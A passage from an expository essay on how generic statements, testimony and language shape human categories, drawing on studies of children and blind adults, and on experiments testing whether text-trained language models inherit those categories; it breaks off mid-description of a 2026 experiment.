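Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie reply that essentialism has two separable parts. One is the belief that a category is a natural kind, with strict boundaries and members that are alike in hidden ways. The other is the belief that an underlying cause, such as blood or genes, makes something a member. They argue that researchers shouldn't draw negative conclusions about generics from a test of only one part. They are objecting to an earlier study of adults by Noyes and Keil, but the objection also applies to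 the study of children, since the question about the baby mainly tests belief in an inborn cause. However, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie allow that generics may promote belief in natural kinds more consistently than belief in an underlying essence, which is close to what Noyes and Keil found.

An experiment by Benitez and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly by varying the cause of a trait and the form of the sentence separately. Some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are born with it, and others heard that it is because people teach them to paint it. Two more groups heard the same explanations about "this Zarpie". The children who heard generics later saw the group as more innate and inflexible than those who heard about individuals, even when the generics gave painting as the cause. In another experiment, one speaker said that Zarpies have striped hair and a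 second replied, "No they don't!" Children who heard this exchange became more essentialist than children who heard the second speaker insist that only "this Zarpie" has striped hair. The first exchange left it unclear whether Zarpies have striped hair at all, so the children must have been responding to both speakers talking about Zarpies as a kind.

The two sides agree that adults tend to see a group's features as innate after hearing generics about biological traits, but not after generics about social ones. They disagree about how early children become sensitive to this difference. In Noyes and Keil's experiment, six-year-olds already paid close attention to the content of the generics, while the striped-hair experiment suggests that the form of the sentence also affects children, whatever its content. These findings could both be true if the form strengthens children's belief in a hidden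 nature and the content then strengthens or weakens it.

In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benítez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Parents who used more generics had children with more essentialist and stereotyped beliefs, even when the generics went against stereotypes, as "girls play football" does. This study can't show that the generics caused the beliefs, because the third Zarpie study found that essentialist parents use more generics, and these parents may also influence their children in other ways.

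Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie don't expect generics to have this effect on every category. Children won't suppose that hammers share a hidden nature, whatever they hear, because hammers have too few known features in common. They already suppose that tigers share one, because tigers look and behave so much alike. Social groups lie in between, so generic wording may matter most for them. People also use generics more often for animals than for artifacts, both in ordinary conversation and in experiments that control for what they know about the items.

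### The same test on models

Training text contains an enormous number of generics, so a model trained on it might have learned to draw the same conclusions from them that people do. Early tests of property induction in models couldn't show this, because they varied what the statements were about but not how widely they applied. Han and colleagues (2024), for example, used a set of arguments that psychologists had published in 1990. Such arguments can show whether a model extends a property of robins to other birds, but not whether it draws a stronger conclusion from "robins" than from "some robins".

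Other researchers then studied how models handle exceptions to generics, and how they interpret generics compared with words such as "all". Padmanabhan and colleagues combined the two lines of research by repeating Gelman, Star and Flukes's experiment with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, because the original used pictures. They began with ten models and, like the psychologists, first checked that each one understood the materials.

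The first check used photographs from 1,222 categories. For each category, a model received five photographs and answered four questions about each one. If the photograph showed an aardvark, for instance, the questions were whether it contained an aardvark, a cougar, a panda or stained glass. A model passed a category only if it answered all 20 questions correctly. The best model passed 66% of the categories and the worst passed 15%.

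The second check tested "all" and "some", using pictures and short descriptions. A model might read that 12 of the 20 blocks on a table are red and 8 are blue, and then be asked whether all of them are red, or whether some are. Many models wrongly answered no when every object had the colour in question. Only two models got nearly everything right in both formats. Both were versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about four billion and eight billion parameters.

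For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 categories that both models had recognised perfectly, half of them animate and half inanimate. They invented the properties so that the models couldn't rely on stored facts. Some were nonsense, such as being "daxable", and others sounded scientific, such as having "the T9 hormone". For example, a model saw a picture of a bear, read that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" are daxable, and had to say whether this bear is daxable. In a version without pictures, the question was about "my bear". With different wordings, the two versions had 72,000 questions in total.

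A plain yes or no would have hidden small differences, so the researchers used the probabilities behind the answer. They added up the probabilities of "yes" in its various spellings, did the same for "no", and calculated a relative "yes" probability:

relative "yes" probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words, the score would be 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Both models' average scores were highest after "all", lower after the generic and lowest after "some". This matches the human ordering, with and without pictures.

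The models can only have learned this ordering from language. The bears are the same whether a speaker says "bears" or "some bears", so a learner could not discover the ordering by watching bears. This makes it a clear case of an inherited pattern of inference. But the pattern depends on the words "all" and "some" and on the bare plural, and it works for any category, so it is weak evidence about whether a model's concept of a bear resembles a person's. A model could also place the bare plural between "all" and "some" without any idea of a kind. Writers sometimes use a bare plural for a whole kind and sometimes for a few members, as in "mosquitoes are torturing me", and a model that was unsure which was meant would give an intermediate answer.

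After a generic statement, the models were less likely to extend the property to an inanimate thing than to an animate one. They may have learned this because people use generics mostly for animals. They may also have learned the expectation behind that habit, that animals of one kind share more properties than a reader has yet heard about. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Padmanabhan and colleagues know of no study that has given people the same test with inanimate categories, so it is unclear whether people would show the same difference.

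The researchers also checked whether the models were reacting only to surface wording. They gave the models sentences without any question and added a second wording for each meaning, pairing "every bear" with "all bears", "certain bears" with "some bears", and "a bear" with "bears". They recorded the numbers inside the model at the end of each sentence and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. If the model had registered only the wording, the six types of sentence should have formed six separate clusters. In the early layers of the larger model, the types were mostly mixed. By the middle layers, they were grouped by meaning, with "every" beside "all", "certain" beside "some", and the two forms of generic together.

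This makes it unlikely that the model treats a generic as a sentence with a missing "all". But the researchers didn't alter these internal numbers to see whether the answers changed, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses them when it answers. Both models had also been post-trained to follow instructions, so the human ordering may not come from text prediction alone.

### When a generic should give way

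Because generics allow exceptions, a conclusion drawn from one should give way to better information. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but not after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *default reasoning*. In deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

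Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. In one, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, and Republicans are not. The right response is to draw no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. On the 15 patterns that experts don't dispute, two of the best models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 96% when they answered with a plain yes or no. Guessing would give 50%. The models answered much the same way when the sentences were about invented kinds, such as "zarpies", which suggests that they were following the form of the argument rather than recalling facts.

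Many of the better models did worse when they had to reason step by step before answering. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although two versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read wrong answers from three of the models. In some, the model treated an exception as proof that the generic was false, as if it contained the word "all". In others, the model insisted on strict proof when the question was only what one could reasonably infer.

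To test this confusion directly, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether the conclusion of each argument is a reasonable inference from the generic, whether it strictly follows from the generic, and whether it strictly follows when the premise is stated with "all". The correct answers for the arguments in the table are yes, no and yes. The figures are the approximate percentage of "yes" answers, averaged over all 28 models.

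| Argument | Reasonable, from generic | Strict, from generic | Strict, from "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute, Chuck is a cat, so Chuck is cute | 81 | 75 | 75 |
| Adults have driving licences, Mary has none, so Mary isn't an adult | 80 | 66 | 69 |
| Birds fly, Tweety is a bird and a sparrow, so Tweety flies | 76 | 69 | 68 |
| Birds fly, whales swim, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 73 | 70 | 65 |

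When asked what strictly follows from a statement, the models on average hardly distinguished "cats" from "all cats". Models that did better on reasonable inferences tended to do worse on the strict question about the same generic. They may have treated generics as universal statements, failed to distinguish reasonable inferences from strict ones, or been biased toward answering yes. Current models are much more capable, so these scores don't indicate how they would perform.

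These results are compatible with Qwen3-VL showing the human ordering. A model could give "yes" a relative probability of 0.95 after "all bears" and 0.8 after "bears", and still answer yes both times. It would have learned that a generic supports a weaker expectation, but not how to apply that difference when asked about logic.

People also blur this distinction to some extent, since adults sometimes remember a sentence about "all" members of a category as a generic. The models may have picked up some of this looseness from human writing. Kirkpatrick and Sterken can't say how much, because they scored the models against the judgments of experts, which ordinary people don't always share. For example, a person who knows that an individual breaks one rule about its kind is often reluctant to assume that it follows the others, although the experts say she should.

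## Testimony: what children accept on trust and what people born blind know about appearance

A generic statement such as "bears sleep through the winter" teaches a child about bears only if she believes the person who says it, and she can rarely check. Psychologists have studied when children accept a claim that conflicts with what they see, and what children believe about things they can't see. They have also studied adults blind from birth, who depend on other people for most of what they know about how a zebra or a flamingo looks.

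### When children believe what they hear

The names in Gelman and Markman's experiment were surprising but believable, since a fish can look like a dolphin. Jaswal (2004), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear*, gave three- and four-year-olds names that seemed plainly wrong. For example, an adult called a cat-like animal a dog, and Jaswal tested whether the children then reasoned about it as a dog. Four-year-olds were more reluctant than three-year-olds to do so. They overcame this reluctance when the adult indicated, directly or by a hint, that she had chosen the word on purpose.

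The older children seem to have suspected a slip of the tongue. Their behavior, like that of the infants who ignored recorded words, is hard to explain if a name is just one more feature of an object, because the older children heard "dog" whether or not the adult seemed to mean it.

Children also keep track of who has been right before. In *Children's Use of True and False Statements* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004), two adults named objects that three- and four-year-olds already knew, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The adults then gave different names to an unfamiliar object, and children who could tell which adult had been accurate tended to accept the name that adult gave.

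Even so, children readily believe a false claim when they have no reason to doubt the speaker. In *The Quest for Truth*, an experimenter told 144 children that the smallest of several dolls was the heaviest, and 125 of them then pointed to that doll as the heaviest. The experimenter's accent, local or foreign, made no difference. The experimenter then left the children alone with the dolls, and on returning asked if they had anything to say. With a local speaker, 28% said the claim was wrong, compared with 15% with a foreign one. This difference was borderline significant, and it may reflect whom the children felt able to correct rather than whom they believed.

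Children who accept a claim must still decide which other things it applies to. *Get Your Facts Right* describes an experiment in which preschoolers learned a fact about an unfamiliar object. If the fact was "It comes from a place called Modi", they extended it only to objects of the same kind, as they did with a new name. If it was "My uncle gave this to me", they were more likely to pick objects of other kinds. Neither sentence was a generic statement about a whole kind, so the children must have relied on what they already knew about origins and gifts.

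Children can't check some claims at all. Harris and Koenig (2006), in *How Children Learn About Science and Religion*, reviewed what children believe about things they can't observe, such as germs, the work of the brain and the shape of the earth. They point out that children also accept what they hear about God and the afterlife, where nobody can supply the kind of observations that support the scientific claims. Testimony therefore does more than pass on other people's observations. Some children distinguish the scientific claims from the religious ones, perhaps because adults talk about them differently. A parent tells a child to wash off the germs, but doesn't usually say she believes in germs. This difference also appears in writing, so a text-trained model could learn from it too, but the model can't hear a hesitation or see a speaker point at the wrong animal.

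### What blind adults know about animals

Landau and Gleitman (1985) found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can detect it only with their eyes. The philosopher John Locke was therefore too pessimistic when he argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On his view, such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but suppose that "yellow" was the name of a texture. Kelli's knowledge was general, so it leaves open how much detail language can convey.

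Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this with 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did the tasks online. The researchers chose animals because blind people are unlikely to have touched an elephant or a killer whale. Participants worked only from the animals' names, in print or Braille.

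Participants first ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height. The average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were almost the same, but individuals differed much more. For size, agreement with the online group's ranking averaged 81% among sighted participants and 50% among blind participants. For height, the averages were 62% and 30%. Both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows and giraffes as taller than elephants.

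Participants also sorted 30 animals into piles three times, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. Kim and colleagues recorded which animals each person had paired together, then calculated how closely these pairings matched. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The last row gives a score for the words sighted people used to describe their own piles, which is higher when people use fewer words and agree on them.

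| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| One sighted person compared with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| One blind person compared with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people described the piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Individual blind people differed reliably from sighted people on texture but not on shape, though even on texture the two groups as a whole sorted the animals alike. For colour, sighted people made piles such as a white one of polar bear, sheep and swan and a pink one of pig and flamingo, while blind people's piles showed no such groups. For each of the other features, over 30% of the blind participants gave answers that the researchers couldn't distinguish from those of sighted people, but no blind participant did so for colour.

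In another task, participants chose whether an animal has skin, scales, feathers or fur. Sighted people gave the expected answer 83% of the time and blind people 69%. Nearly everyone knew that pigeons have feathers. The groups differed over mammals with little hair. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, 45% thought that rhinos do, and 30% thought that elephants do.

### Working out looks from kind and purpose

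The table shows that when sorting animals, blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though sighted people described their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words. Sighted people's descriptions of shape were long and inconsistent, but blind people sorted by shape much as they did. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if blind people learned what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, for instance that elephants are gray, the two groups would instead agree most about the features that are easiest to put into words.

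Kim and colleagues propose that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and where it lives. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can conclude that they have wings and feathers without ever hearing one described. This works for shape and texture, which related animals tend to share, but not for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

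The blind participants' mistakes support this account. Saying that hippos have fur is reasonable for someone who knows only that they are land mammals. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted ones to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are so fine that they are hard to see, so blind people were right more often by inference than sighted people were by sight.

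The best evidence comes from a task in which participants heard the names of three animals and picked the one with the most different shape. In some trials, one animal differed most in shape and another differed in kind. Given parrot, giraffe and ostrich, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot, which lacks the long neck and legs, while 63% of blind people picked the giraffe, which isn't a bird. Given wolf, gorilla and bear, most sighted people picked the wolf and most blind people the gorilla. The blind adults seem to have used an animal's name to infer its looks, whereas the children in Gelman and Markman's study had let the name override looks they could see.

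Kim and colleagues can't exclude an explanation that goes back to Locke. Blind people know roundness from touch, so they can understand a description of a shape, but nothing they have felt corresponds to white. This would also produce better agreement on shape than on colour, though it doesn't explain why so many of them picked the giraffe.

A later study by Kim and other colleagues looked for aspects of colour that people can reason about. Bedny, its senior author, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that many people share Locke's intuition that a blind person could learn arbitrary facts about colour but would lack any deeper understanding. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study, which had 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. Only half of the blind participants, but nearly all the sighted ones, gave yellow as a common colour for bananas.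 But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

The researchers then asked about things that nobody could have seen or heard described. Participants imagined an island with an unknown civilisation, where they found, for example, a green gem that the islanders used for power, and guessed whether the next gem would be green too. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, which depended on whether the object was natural or made by people, and on whether its colour served a purpose. They could not have remembered the answers, so they must have been applying a general understanding of why things have the colours they do.

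Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects formed 30 pairs of similar shape, and in each pair, having many colours helps only one object serve its purpose. For example, a fairy tale book has to attract children, but an instruction manual doesn't. Similarly, fruit candies use colour to indicate flavour, which mild painkillers don't need to do.

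Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for objects that benefit from them, and the effect was equally large in both groups. Twenty other sighted people had rated how much colour helps each object to work, and these ratings correlated with the estimates of both blind people (0.82) and sighted people (0.84). The two groups tended to give different reasons for their estimates. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, whereas a blind participant said that such books are for children and colours catch a child's attention.

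Some of these answers may be remembered rather than inferred. A blind person may have often heard people call storybooks colourful, and people can give a sensible reason for an answer they actually remembered. The invented objects on the island are better evidence of reasoning, and the answers about storybooks show that people apply similar reasons to things they know.

### Could word statistics do the same work?

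In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) objected that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too soon. They used programs that learn an embedding for each word by predicting the words around it and have no mechanism for reasoning about kinds. To find what a program had learned about an animal such as the shark, they measured which of "skin", "scales", "fur" and "feathers" was closest to "shark". The closest word was the correct covering more often than chance, and the distances between animal words correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and colour.

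The programs also captured shape much better than colour. Kim and colleagues had taken this pattern in blind people as a sign of inference, but here it came from word statistics alone. Lewis and colleagues then asked how blind people learn that an ostrich is a bird, and showed that the embeddings contain much of this classification too. Their method also worked for verbs such as "twinkle" and "sparkle". Bedny and others had earlier found that blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar such verbs are correlated at 0.90. Distances between the verbs' embeddings correlated at 0.63 with the blind group's judgments and 0.59 with the sighted group's.

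In their *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that blind people get this knowledge through language but disagreed with Lewis et al. about how. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the program. The program matched people on shape but not on texture, and made mistakes that no person made, such as giving feathers to goldfish. Kim, Elli and Bedny also gave the example of an invented animal, the florb. Anyone who hears that florbs are birds can conclude at once that they have feathers and wings, but a program that only tracks a word's neighbours would first need many sentences containing "florb".

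Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, objected that colours may be easy to put into words without people often mentioning them. Speakers tend to leave out what their listeners already know, so they seldom say that an elephant is gray. Ostarek and colleagues searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals in the sorting task. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the usual one, as with "white elephant". Only a quarter of all the colour mentions gave an animal's usual colour. Blind people might therefore learn from descriptions after all, and be unsure about colour because the descriptions are misleading.

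Kim, Elli and Bedny answered in *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019) that blind people aren't misled in this way. When blind people named the colours of their piles, they gave an animal's usual colour more often than the unusual one, although less consistently than sighted people. Many of the odd colours in the subtitles came from names such as the Red Lion Hotel and the Pink Panther, which a listener knows not to take as descriptions of real animals. A listener also learns something different from a generic such as "crows are black" than from a statement about one bird, such as "this crow is white".

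This reply is convincing against simple counts of which words occur together. But if blind people can pick out the informative descriptions, they do learn some colours from being told. Ostarek and colleagues also point out that nobody can infer how something looks from its kind without first learning the kinds, probably from what other people say. They conclude that description and inference depend on each other too closely for either to come first.

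Later evidence suggests that blind people do draw on word statistics. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reanalysed an experiment in which blind and sighted people had to decide whether something was a real word. Having many close neighbours in an embedding space made from text sped up recognition of a word more for blind participants than for sighted ones. The task tested only word recognition, so the result shows that blind people are sensitive to these statistics, but not that they learn what things look like from them.

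The programs in this dispute were also much simpler than current language models. They gave "crow" the same embedding in every sentence, whereas a model such as GPT-4 represents each word according to its context. Hauptman and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 trained only on text gave "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. Text therefore contains the usual colours of animals, for a learner that reads enough of it and can distinguish a description of an animal from a hotel's name. A blind person hears far less language in a lifetime than such a model reads, and remembers less of it, so a rule such as "birds have feathers" is more useful to her than a long list of facts.

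### Where blind and sighted people's concepts still differ

Blind and sighted people differ most about animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, both groups judged how similar pairs of words were in meaning. One group's judgments accounted for 87% of the variation in the other's for verbs about the mouth, but only 47% for mammals and 37% for birds. Blind people also agreed less with one another about birds than sighted people did, so they don't simply share a different view of birds.

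Gestures can reveal knowledge that people find hard to put into words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to convey words without speaking, allowing six seconds for each. The two groups were equally likely to gesture for things they could handle, such as a spoon, which people usually convey by pretending to use it. Blind people produced fewer gestures for animals and for large objects such as bridges, and they were less likely to trace an outline in the air or act out an animal with their bodies. When the same people listed features in words, the groups had much in common but differed in detail, particularly for animals.

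In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) had 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. Vision ratings averaged 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, which was not a reliable difference. Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 against 2.74), except for animals. The researchers asked about people in general because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for vision every time. The similar vision ratings therefore show that blind people know how others experience a goldfish, but not that sight plays any part in their own concept of one.

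An experiment by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) separates these two things more clearly. Many of its blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables correctly. But when they judged which ones were alike, even those who knew the colours relied on colour less than sighted people did. The gap between knowing how people use a category and using it in one's own decisions therefore occurs in humans too.

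*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites research that found a form of colour knowledge derived from language in the brains of both blind and sighted people. Sighted people had a second form, derived from their senses.

Blind and sighted people also differ on verbs, though not always the ones a sighted person might expect. In *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, Bao and Hasson (2024) took embeddings of 300 numbers per word and, for each group and type of verb, kept only the numbers that helped predict the group's similarity judgments. For verbs about giving off light, such as "glow", they kept nearly the same numbers for both groups, with an overlap of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was smaller for verbs of motion, such as "float", where blind people's judgments reflected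 social and mental meanings more. The numbers kept for verbs of knowledge, such as "learn", also overlapped more with those for verbs of sight, such as "look", among sighted people (0.42) than among blind people (0.04). Bao and Hasson chose the numbers to fit these particular judgments, so the exact overlaps may not hold for other verbs.

Some of these differences start early. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, compared 36 blind children aged one to four with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", though some said them before the age of two. Lack of exposure is unlikely to be the reason, because blind children hear much the same language as sighted ones, including visual words, according to research that Speed and colleagues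 cite.

The newest study, *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026), is harder to interpret. It analysed one-minute spoken descriptions by 22 blind and 26 sighted Italian speakers of what words such as "penguin" and "jealousy" mean. The researchers scored how unpredictably each person moved from one property to the next. Only the sighted people scored higher for abstract words than for concrete ones. The researchers suggest that blind people learn about penguins largely as everyone learns about jealousy, through language and context.

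The suggestion is plausible, but the score can't support it. The researchers measured the distance in meaning between successive steps of a description, and counted a step as large if it was at least as big as that description's own median. About half the steps are then bound to be large. If *p* is the proportion of large steps, the score is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Whatever the person talked about, a description with four steps of different sizes has two large ones and scores exactly 1, and a description with five has three large ones and scores 0.97. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the number of steps. Lenci and colleagues (2013) provide better support. In their earlier analysis of the same participants, blind people mentioned fewer perceptual features of concrete things than sighted people did, and said more about the things' surroundings. For a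 pencil, they were less likely to say that it is cylindrical and more likely to mention paper.

### What blind people have that a text-trained model lacks

A blind person's knowledge of zebras does not prove that a model could learn the same from text, because blind people have never learned from language alone. They have stroked dogs, handled feathers and heard crows, so when somebody tells them that a bear is bigger than a man and covered in fur, they know what fur feels like and how big a man is. They also learn in conversation, where they can ask whether a zebra's stripes are raised, notice that a speaker sounds unsure, and decide, as Jaswal's four-year-olds did, that somebody has used the wrong word. Many participants in these studies also have a little sight. In the gesture experiment, 18 of the 30 blind people could perceive light, and one participant in the study of touch had gone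 blind at the age of five.

Colour is the clearest case, since nothing in touch or hearing resembles it. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many also associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. They almost certainly learned this from other people, which is good evidence that language conveys how colours are related, at least to a learner who already has other senses. This evidence does not show whether text could connect the word "red" to the colour itself.

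Hauptman and colleagues gave the text-only GPT-4 their questions about manufactured objects. Like people, it estimated more colours for the objects that benefit from them. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals, which was lower than the correlation between the two human groups. It also estimated far more colours for scrapbooking tape than any participant. When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated more strongly with those of the blind participants (0.60) than with those of the sighted ones (0.23), though with 30 pairs some of that gap could be chance.

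GPT-4's explanations, however, could sound like those of a sighted person. When asked about the instruction manual, a blind participant reasoned that a single colour would make it easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4's answer began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. Sighted people wrote most of the text it learned from, and it had learned both their answers and their way of justifying them.

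## The argument that text-trained models inherit human categories

Some researchers argue that a text-trained model should pick up human categories from people's writing, just as GPT-4 picked up the way sighted people justify their answers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People sort the world into categories, and what they write depends on those categories.
2. Knowing the categories therefore helps to predict the text.
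3. A good enough predictor must represent whatever helps it predict.
4. So a good enough predictor of human text will represent human categories, whatever categories it would have found from raw observation.

A reader gave an early version of the argument in a comment on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The reader pointed out that a program that has to predict the English captions under photographs benefits from representing the pictures in terms of English speakers' concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions a stronger view, that learning a language is the same thing as acquiring the categories its words express. That view would make the conclusion true almost by definition. The numbered version is more useful because each step could turn out to be false.

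### What a predictor gains from two kinds of tomato

Cooks treat the tomato as a vegetable, while botanists treat it as a fruit because it develops from a flower and contains seeds. Suppose half the passages about tomatoes in a collection are recipes and half are botany. When cooks say what a tomato is, they write "vegetable" 90% of the time and "fruit" 10%, and botanists do the opposite. The table compares three predictors using these invented numbers. Each figure is the average training penalty, so lower is better.

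| What the predictor expects | Recipes | Botany | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fruit" 90% of the time everywhere | 2.08 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Either word, equally often | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Vegetable" 90% of the time in recipes, "fruit" 90% of the time in botany | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The predictor that always uses the botanists' category does worst, even though that category is scientifically correct. Training rewards a model for predicting what writers will say, so it favours the predictor that keeps both categories and uses each where it applies.

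A predictor could get the lowest penalty by memorising two facts about the word "tomato", without having a general category of vegetables. Categories become useful when there are many foods to learn about. Suppose a predictor has to learn how strongly each of 1,000 foods goes with each of 50 words, such as "roast" or "seed", in both kinds of text. Storing every combination takes 100,000 numbers. If the foods in each kind of text fall into ten categories, the predictor needs only 2,000 entries for which category each food belongs to and 1,000 for how strongly each category goes with each word.

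Categories also help a predictor handle unfamiliar words. If "chayote" has appeared in its training text only once, in "add the chayote and the other vegetables", a predictor that has learned the category "vegetable" can predict that cooks will peel it, salt it and serve it with the main course. If it stored every combination of words separately, it would need more recipes containing "chayote" to make those predictions.

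### How categories get into text

The first premise requires people to use their categories regularly enough to leave a pattern. Gelman and Roberts (2017), in *How language shapes the cultural inheritance of categories*, give a reason to expect such regularity. They argue that a word's category stays stable because people assume the word has a correct use, and that it can change because people assume the category has a hidden nature. People can go on talking about sharks while biologists revise their account of what makes an animal a shark.

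Gelman and Roberts also describe a loop between categories and cultural practices. One of their examples of a generic is "women are nurturing". A society that accepts it may steer women into caring for children, and people then see more women doing so and repeat the generic. A model trained on that society's writing would learn from both statements of the belief and descriptions of the behaviour it helped produce.

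The assumption about hidden natures is less secure, since Noyes and Keil found that young children often attribute a group's traits to upbringing. But the inheritance argument depends mainly on the assumption about correct use. Nobody corrects a model during text prediction the way an adult corrects a child who calls a whale a fish, but the model learns from writers who were corrected that way themselves.

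*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) describes a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered. Its best example is number. Very few people could invent words for exact quantities, but almost everyone can learn them. People who have no number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if they live among others who count. A child can learn in a few years a counting system that a society took much longer to develop.

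According to the inheritance argument, a powerful enough learner that has to predict the next word will go beyond patterns among words and recover the structure that produced them, described as "the world through human eyes". The qualification "human eyes" is important because the model learns about the world as people have divided it up for their own purposes.

But people don't all divide the world into the same categories. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) reports that chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently. Both groups have written a great deal about water, so a model trained on their writing inherits at best several human concepts of it rather than one, along with some ability to tell from context which one a writer is using.

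Text also over-represents the categories of people who write. Another comment on Wentworth's essay describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may be completely imaginary. A model trained only on those anthropologists' accounts would inherit their misunderstanding instead of the navigators' concept.

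### Must a good predictor represent what helps it?

The theory behind the third premise concerns data produced by a process that the predictor can't observe directly. In the tomato example, the hidden fact is whether a passage is a recipe or botany. A predictor can start with a probability of 0.5 for each and update it after every word by Bayes' rule:

P(recipe | word) = P(recipe) × P(word | recipe) / P(word)

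If "simmer" is 19 times as likely in a recipe as in a botany text, seeing it raises the probability of a recipe from 0.5 to 0.95. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls such a set of probabilities a *belief state*. The paper draws on a mathematical theory of prediction showing that an ideal predictor has to track its belief state, because two histories that lead to different beliefs can have different futures.

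Shai and colleagues tested whether real networks do this. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings built from three letters and generated by a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal pattern. They fitted a linear formula to the network's internal numbers and recovered nearly the same pattern.

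In a second process, many belief states led to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between the next-symbol predictions (0.31). So the network kept information that made no difference to the next symbol. This matters for categories because knowing that a tomato is a fruit could help a model predict the next paragraph even if it doesn't help predict the next word.

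These were small networks trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six ordinary open language models, with no further training, long strings of letters from 40 such processes, most of them newly invented. Linear formulas could still recover the belief states from the models' internal numbers, with best R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced a model's belief state with an unrelated one, its predictions became much worse, which is good evidence that the model was using the belief state to make them.

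Strings of letters are still very different from recipes. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. One language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed the model's internal numbers towards one of eight unrelated features. The program treated the eight features as if they were arranged in a ring, and switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on the text alone.

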